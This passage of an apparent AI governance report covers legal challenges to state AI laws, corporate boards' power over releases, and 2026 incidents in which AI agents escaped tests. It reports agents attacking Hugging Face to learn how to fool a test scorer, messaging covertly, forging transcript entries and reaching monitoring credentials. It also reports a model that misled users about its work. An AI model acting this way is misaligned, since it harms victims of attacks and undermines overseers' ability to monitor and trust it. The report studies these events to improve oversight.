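The suits were probably only one reason for the rewrite. Legislators had already postponed the Act once after failing to agree on changes, and Colorado's attorney general, who would have had to enforce it, was sceptical of it. But the suits added pressure as the start date approached. xAI won much of what it wanted without proving that the Act was unconstitutional. Other states still don't know whether a similar law would survive a court challenge, which may discourage them from passing one.

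The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are open to different legal challenges. The equal protection argument has little to do with safety reports. The interstate commerce argument also looks fairly weak, because the laws treat local and outside developers alike. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from confined pigs even though they mostly affected farmers in other states.

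A First Amendment challenge is a greater threat to these laws because they require companies to publish documents. Courts usually accept rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but are stricter when a state makes them express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and similar categories. A developer could make the same objection to explaining its view of catastrophic risk. California could reply that a safety framework describes how the company tests and protects its own product. Conway left open in *Garcia* whether AI output is speech. A ruling that it is would strengthen developers' position in both constitutional and liability cases.

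Outsiders can try to influence such a ruling with an amicus brief, in which someone who is not a party to the case offers the court arguments or expertise. In June 2025, the free speech group FIRE submitted one in Garcia, *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which stressed how much the status of AI output matters for free speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the defendants needed permission to appeal early because a federal court's refusal to dismiss a case does not automatically allow an early appeal. The case settled before an appeals court decided the question.

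People outside a lawsuit can use an amicus brief to correct a technical misunderstanding or warn the judge about a ruling's effects on other cases. A safety researcher could use one to explain what a red-team test measures. But groups outside government usually need the court's permission or the parties' consent to file, and the judge can ignore the brief. A brief is also a poor way to introduce new test results, because the other side cannot cross-examine the author. A researcher who wants a jury to weigh new results usually has to find a party willing to call her as an expert witness.

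## Whether a company board can stop a release

A company's board can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve large contracts and can order management to delay or cancel a product. They don't need a regulator's consent or proof that anyone has been hurt. However, they normally leave release decisions to managers, and overruling them can cost the company a lot of money.

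### What directors owe and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A board could therefore lawfully hold back a model because an accident might ruin the company, but its legal position would be weaker if it gave up profits only to protect people unconnected to the company.

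A public benefit corporation (PBC) largely avoids that difficulty. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. Directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. But the board decides how much weight each gets, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Someone injured by a model can't sue the directors for giving the public's interests too little weight. PBC status therefore lets directors stop a release for the public's sake but rarely forces them to.

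Directors also have a duty to monitor serious risks, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, or if they have one and deliberately ignore its warnings. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though food safety was central to the business.

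For a frontier developer, this duty probably means regular reports to the board on dangerous capabilities, security and incidents, and a record that directors discussed them. It does not require directors to reach the right answer, so a board that reads an alarming test result, debates it and approves the release anyway has probably complied.

*Caremark* claims are also hard to win when the company has broken no law. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed one against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke any law. The state frontier laws could make such claims easier to win, since a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework now breaks the law.

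### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

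The crisis is limited evidence about whether a board can stop a release, because the directors were not trying to stop one. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the directors dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff would have much less reason to resign over a three-month delay to one model than over the loss of their chief executive. But the episode showed that a board's legal power gives it little control if the employees and the money can move to another company.

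The old board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in 2022.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from both officials, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to the new version if OpenAI met certain conditions. The table lists the main conditions, taken from Delaware's summary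 and the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), and what has happened since.

| Subject | Power or duty on paper | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The same people fill most seats on both boards |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter; little is public about how directors apply it |
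| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the foundation's board has an "effective approval right" over safety matters and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Two formal requests for delay before May 2026 |
| Independence | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings; another foundation director must also stay off it within a year | Zico Kolter chairs the committee; Paul Christiano joined only the foundation's board in September 2026 |
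| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission; senior staff are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter | No report had appeared by early September; the content of any meetings is not public |

The yearly report goes beyond ordinary PBC law. Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, although The Conversation's article suggests that every PBC has to report to the public each year.

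Kolter, a computer scientist, gave the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. He testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's compliance with the conditions, welcomed this testimony but noted that the dates and reasons remain unknown. A week's delay for a missing test would be far weaker evidence of independence than a month's delay that management opposed.

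The committee's authority over training and internal testing is less clear. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment" and lets it require "mitigation measures", but the only example it gives of a halt concerns releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from internal tests, before any release. OpenAI could clear up much of this doubt by publishing the contract that sets out the committee's approval right.

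Staffing is another weakness. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. A campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card*, claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the committee properly. The text is less specific. It requires the company to supply the resources and staff that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The board can therefore act if the committee lacks staff. Taylor may not prioritise this, since he testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

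Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation overruled the board, mostly the same people would be making both decisions. Shareholders have some influence too, because they can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

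The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. It owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain put its stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a cancelled release cut that value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion, roughly ten times the minimum it plans to spend this year. It will also receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could favour speed over caution. The rule against considering shareholders' financial interests should stop directors from weighing these gains and losses, because the foundation is itself a shareholder, but they may not be able to ignore a possible $10 billion loss.

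OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and some critics think this weakened the conditions. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but its legal effect is probably small because the conditions explicitly mention safety and require the company to follow the OpenAI Charter, which has a section on long-term safety.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep it a charity and had enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make the defendants pay a reported $130 billion to $150 billion.

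On 18 May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). The jury decided that he had known of the relevant conduct as early as 2021 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* attributes the dismissal to the jury). Musk said he would appeal.

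The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the verdict form covered only the time limits. The case therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity, and it gives other boards no guidance on how far a nonprofit may go in pursuing profit. A donor's lawsuit is also an unreliable way to enforce a mission, because it depends on one person's timing and motives. An attorney general, by contrast, can supervise the charity continuously.

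### Anthropic's trust and the older technology companies

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Its appointees have included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who joined the board in 2025.

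The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are more independent than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but their power is less direct. They can choose company directors who care about safety, but they have no published right to halt a release themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust did not say how large. There is no public case of the trust, or the directors it chose, blocking a model.

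Neither Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, nor Meta has published an arrangement comparable to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, but their members work for the company. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's. If Meta's directors blocked a release that Zuckerberg wanted, he could replace them. Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions on the company's social networks and has no authority over model releases.

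### Who decided in 2026

Developers made several important decisions about pauses and releases in 2026, but the public record says little about what their boards did.

| Decision | Who decided, so far as the record shows | The board's part |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic, in a new version of its safety framework | Its earlier framework required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the board presumably agreed |
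| August: OpenAI pauses some training and testing as its Astra model nears the highest cyber-risk level | OpenAI, without naming a person | Unknown |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after further agent incidents | OpenAI, without naming a person | Unknown |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the reasons | Press reports mention no role for the board or its committee |
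| September: six companies sign the White House Accord | Company executives, with President Trump | No public sign of board votes |

A board can also approve weaker limits, as in the first decision. Under the new framework, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trust agreed with this or advised against it unsuccessfully.

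OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help. But it was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done, and it sometimes started work without permission or tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The timing was commercially awkward because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched products in the past.

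The sacrifice was limited, though. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and plans to use the shelved model as the basis for further training. The case shows that management can stop a release, but it did not test whether the board could have stopped this one against management's wishes.

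The White House Accord calls for its signatories to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may change little at OpenAI, which already has a safety committee. It could give some directors at Meta a clear responsibility for safety, but they would still keep their seats only as long as Zuckerberg wanted.

### Early knowledge and dependence

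Supporters of relying on boards argue that directors can act earlier and with better information than outsiders. Directors can see a failed test before the public knows the model exists. They can also request more data without proving that the model is dangerous, and Kolter's testimony suggests that these requests alone have delayed releases. A regulator would usually need a legal basis for the same request, and the company might contest it.

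Critics reply that directors depend on what management tells them, and management may not know enough. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It has also acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running on those tests. A committee that relied on the company's reports could hardly have found out sooner. It is not known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

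Boards also depend on investors and have to watch their rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Much of this commits the company for years ahead, so a long pause would leave it with enormous bills and less revenue to pay them. If its rivals kept going, the pause might also do little for public safety. Directors can sincerely believe this, but it is also a convenient belief for anyone who wants to continue.

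On the evidence so far, a board or its committee can probably delay one flawed model for weeks or months, especially if the company has another model to sell. A board seems much less likely to stop training for a year while competitors carry on.

### How other centres can strengthen a board

Outside pressure helps partly because it gives directors an answer to investors. If a shareholder complains about an expensive delay at OpenAI, directors can reply that the conditions forbid them to consider shareholders' profits when deciding a question of safety. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco. His office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

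Disclosure laws can make a company's promises harder to abandon, but only those in the document the law requires. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework provides for a halt to further development when a model reaches a critical level of risk. In May 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain found that the new document omits the commitment to halt development and mostly covers models that the company deploys externally. It also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework provides for tests by third parties. The law therefore gives less help to a director who wants to hold management to the older framework's stricter promises. The board could fix this by insisting that the company include those promises in the new document.

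Lawsuits can help even when they fail. Musk lost, but Kolter and Taylor testified in his case, and their testimony is some of the best public evidence on how OpenAI's board works. *Caremark* suits also give directors a personal reason to ask for safety reports. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of failing to monitor aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

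Insurers paid that settlement, which protects directors but gives insurers a reason to be demanding. Before renewing a policy for a frontier developer's directors, an insurer could ask how often the board receives incident reports and whether anyone has tested its power to halt a model. It could charge more if the answers were poor. This would work best if the insurer employed people who could judge them.

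Outside assessors could give directors information that does not come from management. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees and the publication of results. The assessors would help the board most if they could report directly to its safety committee, without management editing their findings first.

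### What a board paper needs

Directors have little time and may not be specialists, so a researcher should ask them for a specific decision. Suppose she finds that a new model misreports its own actions in 6% of long tasks, compared with 2% for the model already on sale. Her paper to the board could contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Postpone the release planned for 20 March until the rate is 2% or lower; decide by 13 March |
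| Evidence | False accounts in 60 of 1,000 tasks, against 20 of 1,000 for the current model, with five transcripts attached |
| Doubts | Reviewers disagreed about nine cases, and customers' tasks may be easier than the test |
| Objections | The product team thinks customers will notice most false accounts |
| Alternatives | Release on time but without access to outside tools, or give access only to a small group of testers |
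| Ability to reverse | The company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published |
| Owner | A named executive repeats the test and reports back on 3 April |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record who challenged a decision before it was made, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They say the challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the release going ahead. They would also keep the challenger's name out of the public summary, so that a junior researcher can object without suffering for it.

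A paper that bears a date also puts the directors on notice. If they ignore it and an accident follows, they will find it hard to claim in a *Caremark* suit that nobody warned them. The researcher should therefore distinguish what she measured from what she fears, because the board, and later a court, could more easily dismiss an exaggerated warning.

An outside researcher who has written a paper about an OpenAI model could send it to the safety committee and to California's attorney general, whose office can put the finding on the agenda for its meetings with the company.

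## Whether several overseers catch more than one: the 2026 agent incidents

Supporters of policymaking by several independent centres expect overseers with different evidence to notice problems that any one of them would miss. The first substantial test of this argument for frontier AI came in 2026, when AI agents escaped from several developers' tests and training runs and reached other organisations' systems.

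The best-documented case began with OpenAI's tests of how well its models could break into software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that no person directed the individual steps.

### Who learned what, and from whom

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were doing much the same, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and they took the service offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible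 for handling incidents understood how much the agents were communicating.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it as a customer. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its own agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

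| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or did | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI staff | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a cyber test were communicating | Own monitoring |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Own monitoring |
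| By 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into its systems | Own monitoring, as the victim |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its agents had carried out the attack | Own monitoring and the victim |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Announced that its models had broken into three organisations; it later found a fourth incident | Own search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| 29 July to 16 August | METR and Redwood Research | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and why | The developer's records and staff |
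| 24 August | AI Office | Sent its first questions about security, outside testing and monitoring | The developers |
| By 11 September | US Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | Followed the developer's disclosure |
| 21 September | UN scientific panel | Published an account of events from May to July | Apparently the developer's published accounts |
| 28 September | UK AI Security Institute | Reported that an OpenAI model made unrequested attacks in simulations | Its own tests |
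| 30 September | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An official confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies | Not public |
| 6 November | AI Office | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents | Developers' reports and the press |

According to Punto Informatico, agents also attacked Australian, European and American sites, so Australia had reason to investigate too. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of affected services directly. A government that ran one of these sites could therefore have heard about the attack from OpenAI before its parliament did.

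### A toy model of four overseers

Suppose four overseers watch a developer and each has a 50% chance of catching any given problem. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%, so together they catch 93.75% of problems.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the four rely on one common source, such as the developer's own report. In those cases, they all catch the problem or all miss it, so together they catch 50%, the same as one overseer. Their overall rate is the average of 93.75% and 50%, or about 71.9%.

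These numbers are invented, but they help to compare possible improvements.

| Arrangement | Share of problems caught |
|---|---|
| Four overseers, common source in half of cases | 71.9% |
| A fifth overseer joins on the same terms | 73.4% |
| An unlimited number of overseers on the same terms | 75% |
| Four overseers, common source in only a quarter of cases | 82.8% |
| Four overseers, common source in half of cases, but it reveals 80% of problems | 86.9% |

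A fifth overseer adds less than two percentage points. Giving the existing overseers different evidence or improving the report they share helps much more.

The model is too optimistic because it treats noticing a problem as dealing with it. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour on 27 June and left the test running. The model also leaves out false alarms. If each of the four overseers wrongly objected to 5% of safe releases, independently of the others, about 18.5% of safe releases would draw at least one objection. These objections would be a minor nuisance if overseers could only ask questions, but a considerable burden if any one of them could block a release.

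### Who added facts

Hugging Face was the clearest example of redundancy. It had its own records of the attack and did not need OpenAI to tell it that something was wrong. It also published the details sooner. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's long technical account with the short update OpenAI had given by 29 July.

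But Hugging Face was a victim with no authority over OpenAI, so this success is weak evidence about official oversight. It also depended on Hugging Face having a capable security team. If the agents had attacked a small hospital, the staff might not have noticed.

Anthropic searched its own test transcripts only when a rival's embarrassing announcement prompted it to, and it found break-ins dating back to April. The search shows one centre learning from another, but it also suggests that routine checks had not targeted such break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

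METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, used OpenAI's records but explained the attack differently from OpenAI. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The researchers also found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

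These explanations call for different preventive measures. A developer can respond to agents that steal answers by protecting the answers. Agents that try to fool the scorer are attacking a form of oversight, so the developer may have to doubt its other test results too. Sharing a source is therefore less of a problem for overseers if they can read the original records instead of the developer's summary.

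### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI still set many of the limits on METR and Redwood's work. It set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs from May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The version of the report that Redwood Research published lists seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how good the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had responded.

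The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected, then provided more after they pointed out gaps, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to identify which agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other overseers could use this method when a developer chooses which records they see.

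Even the original records were not entirely reliable. The agents had created false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the ones the investigators found were small experiments. The three investigators also had too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

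METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. This is a milder version of the problem with private verifiers who depend on their clients, because even an unpaid investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

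### What public bodies contributed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, relied on OpenAI for access to GPT-6 Astra but produced new evidence of its own. It reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off for these tests. The Institute published the results 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. They may have informed OpenAI's release decision, but they came too late for the first customers.

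The UN panel seems to have added few new facts about the incident. Instead, it connected the events in training and testing and explained them to governments. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of its brief, agents rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI wiping it, and the panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. A good summary can lead a government to act, but it is not a second check for mistakes in the developer's account.

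So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first requests on 24 August, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, which are unrelated to escaped agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient.

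It is unclear whether the Office sent a separate request in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked both companies about the attacks, and unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also mentioned October. But Virkkunen described only the August and November rounds to reporters in Lisbon.

The Commission's November questions could fill an important gap, because they cover the wider pattern that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. By 4 December, the Commission was assessing the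 replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

Less is known about the American inquiries. The FTC reportedly began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it. According to ECO, several US states are also investigating. They could add to the evidence by demanding original logs, since companies asked for another written explanation will mostly repeat what they have already told Brussels.

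### Where information arrived late

One long delay occurred inside OpenAI, whose staff saw the first signs 55 days before the company connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response, but they did not reach the people who could have understood them and stopped the tests. Another outside overseer would not have helped unless it had seen the same alerts.

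OpenAI's own monitoring was also vulnerable. Axios reports that agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets on its systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. If agents can interfere with monitoring as well as bypass access controls, both safeguards may fail for the same reason.

OpenAI disclosed the attack the day after discovering its own role, but did not describe the message board publicly until a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). It published its full report on 26 August. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail. The public would know much less if the company had disclosed only what the law required.

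Public authorities were slower still. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack ended. It asked specific questions about the incidents in November, almost four months after the attack. Virkkunen admitted that by then the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Staffing probably contributed to the delay. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR and Redwood needed three specialists, AI assistance and the developer's cooperation to examine one week of one incident. The Office has to oversee all the main developers, and it can't assume they will cooperate equally well.

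The public record does not show any official overseer detecting one of these incidents before the developer or the victim did. In detecting incidents, public oversight in 2026 was therefore much closer to the toy model's common-source case than to its case of four independent overseers. Other centres were more useful afterwards, when they found further cases, corrected an explanation or tested what newer models might do.

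### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September, Anthropic promised to give such evaluators permanent access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November.

An embedded evaluator could have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. Embedding one would make overseers less dependent on the developer's summaries, provided that the evaluator could see security alerts and internal tests as well as models awaiting release. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had many of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not run the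 main model.

Embedded evaluators still could not stop a test themselves. A sensible compromise would leave that decision to others but let evaluators report an imminent danger directly to the board's safety committee and a public authority, so that managers could no longer keep the warning to themselves.

Embedded evaluators also bring security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a security flaw in one researcher's software let someone steal a key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR believes nobody accessed its most sensitive data, but some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle. An organisation that works inside several developers would be an attractive target for attackers.

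If METR worked inside every frontier developer and all the public authorities relied on its reports, the authorities would all share METR's blind spots. Developers should therefore use several evaluators and let each choose some of its own questions.

### Shared incident reporting

A shared system would send each incident report to several authorities at once and let them compare it with reports from elsewhere. Hugging Face and OpenAI learned that they were dealing with the same incident only when they compared credentials on 20 July. If both had reported technical details to the same office by 16 July, that office might have connected the reports up to four days sooner.

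To be useful, the system would have to accept reports of near misses and reports from victims. The reporting deadlines in the state laws often do not cover early signs that have harmed nobody, and the owner of an affected system may notice something the developer has missed.

Authorities could require other developers to search their own records after a serious report. Anthropic's search suggests that this would find more cases with fairly little effort. The main danger is that a database of new security weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. The office could reduce this risk by initially sharing what happened and what to search for, but not methods that somebody could copy.

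### Early access for public institutes

The most direct way to make overseers more independent is to have public institutes test models before release, which can produce evidence that does not come from the developer's report. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule limited to pre-release tests would not have covered it. To cover such models, public testers would need access before a developer used a powerful model in large internal tests.

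More testing can also cause more incidents. Anthropic's models reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, and Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of agents included independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico. Each new testing site adds a chance of catching a problem, but also another place from which an agent could escape. A few well-secured public laboratories that publish their results would probably be safer than a separate laboratory for every authority.

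An institute also needs enough staff to decide what to test. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. That capacity would add more redundancy than a larger staff that only read compliance documents.

### What data would settle the question

A public register could record who first noticed each incident, when, on what evidence, and whom they told. It should also record whether a second overseer found anything the first had missed. Outsiders currently have to piece this together from company statements and press reports, which omit undisclosed incidents.

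The overlap between two overseers' findings can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose one overseer finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second overseer found half of the first one's incidents, so we can reasonably guess that it found half of all incidents. That implies a total of 30. The two found 25 between them, so they missed about five. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the overseers search independently. If both read the same company report, they will find the same incidents and the estimate will be too low.

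Developers and authorities could also run a controlled test by planting 40 known problems in a set of realistic records and giving the records to four overseers who do not communicate. If each finds 20 and they fail independently, together they should find about 37 or 38. If the combined total is closer to 20, the overseers are mostly finding the same problems. Repeating the test with only the developer's summary would show how much access to the original records adds.

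The AI Office may already have some of the data it would need for a register. It could publish how many incidents the companies reported in their replies, how long each one took to discover, and whether the developer, a victim or someone else noticed it first. It could do this without revealing how the agents escaped.

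## How strong safety evidence must be before a centre acts

Two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let a cyber test continue even though staff knew the agents in it were communicating. Overseers often have to make such decisions before they have proof, and researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wanted AI rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, took a similar position that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They thought a risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" rules. They also called for government to help fund research on risks, and for research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of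 older technology such as search engines.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high standard can delay the very rules that would produce better evidence. They give several reasons to distrust the evidence that already exists:

- Developers choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, but the company never published a report on why.
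- Some harms are much easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly spot a model that insults a group of people, but subtler bias in how it describes them is harder to find.
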